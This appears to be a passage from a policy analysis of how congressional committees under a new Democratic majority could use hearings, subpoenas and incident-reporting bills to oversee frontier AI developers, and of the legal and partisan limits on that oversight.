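The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* explains that minority members can't call a hearing or issue a subpoena. In August, Casar therefore had to ask House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, to arrange hearings with AI executives. Democrats will chair the committees in both chambers from 3 January. Hassan will lead the Senate Homeland Security Committee and plans an early hearing on AI risks. Rep. Robert Garcia will chair the House Oversight Committee, where Casar is a member.

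President Trump can veto bills but not congressional subpoenas, so National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) expects hearings and document requests to come before new laws. It advises companies to review how they retain documents and to list their incidents.

Subpoenas will remain difficult to enforce. The House can hold someone in contempt by a simple majority, but Trump's Justice Department will decide whether to prosecute. The Senate can sue a company, but opponents could filibuster the resolution authorizing the suit, and Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 needed. House subpoenas also expire with each Congress, so a company that delayed until January 2029 might face a new majority with other interests. A committee that wants safety records should issue its subpoenas in the first few months.

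Several of the current bills would send information to Congress automatically, though lawmakers will have to reintroduce them. Rep. Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would tell Congress the most about individual incidents, because the Commerce Department would have to report the most serious threats to it. The FRONTIER Act would send Congress emergency orders but only anonymized totals of incidents. The draft Great American AI Act would add reports on CAISI's work, and the Scientific Integrity Act would add reports on cases where integrity officers were overruled. The AI Kill Switch Act would send incident reports to the Department of Homeland Security.

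Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. That deadline is shorter than any in the bills, but the request isn't legally binding.

Party interest may decide which findings Congress pursues. After the election, Garcia told the president's family to "lawyer up" and promised questions for "anyone who has been in bed with the Trumps" (Common Dreams' *Incoming House Oversight Chair Has Two Words for 'Trump Crime Family'*). A committee with that priority might spend months on Elon Musk's political ties and never ask for xAI's test results. It might also go easier on a developer that had quarrelled with the White House, such as Anthropic. Courts don't strike down a subpoena over members' motives if it has a valid legislative purpose, so remarks like Garcia's probably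 wouldn't invalidate one, though a company's lawyers could quote them in a challenge.

AI safety will also have to compete for lawmakers' attention. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers say they will investigate, and its entries for late November mainly concern Nvidia's compliance with export controls and its decision to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. Lutnick is a target of that inquiry and is also the official who would have to explain why CAISI stopped publishing, but committees may use up their time with him on chips.

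But oversight doesn't always follow party lines. Budd, Banks and Hawley questioned the administration's approach or a leading AI company while their party held power, and several Republicans disagreed with Trump over Nvidia. Committees can make their inquiries harder to dismiss as partisan by sending every frontier developer the same questions and sharing the answers with both parties' staff.
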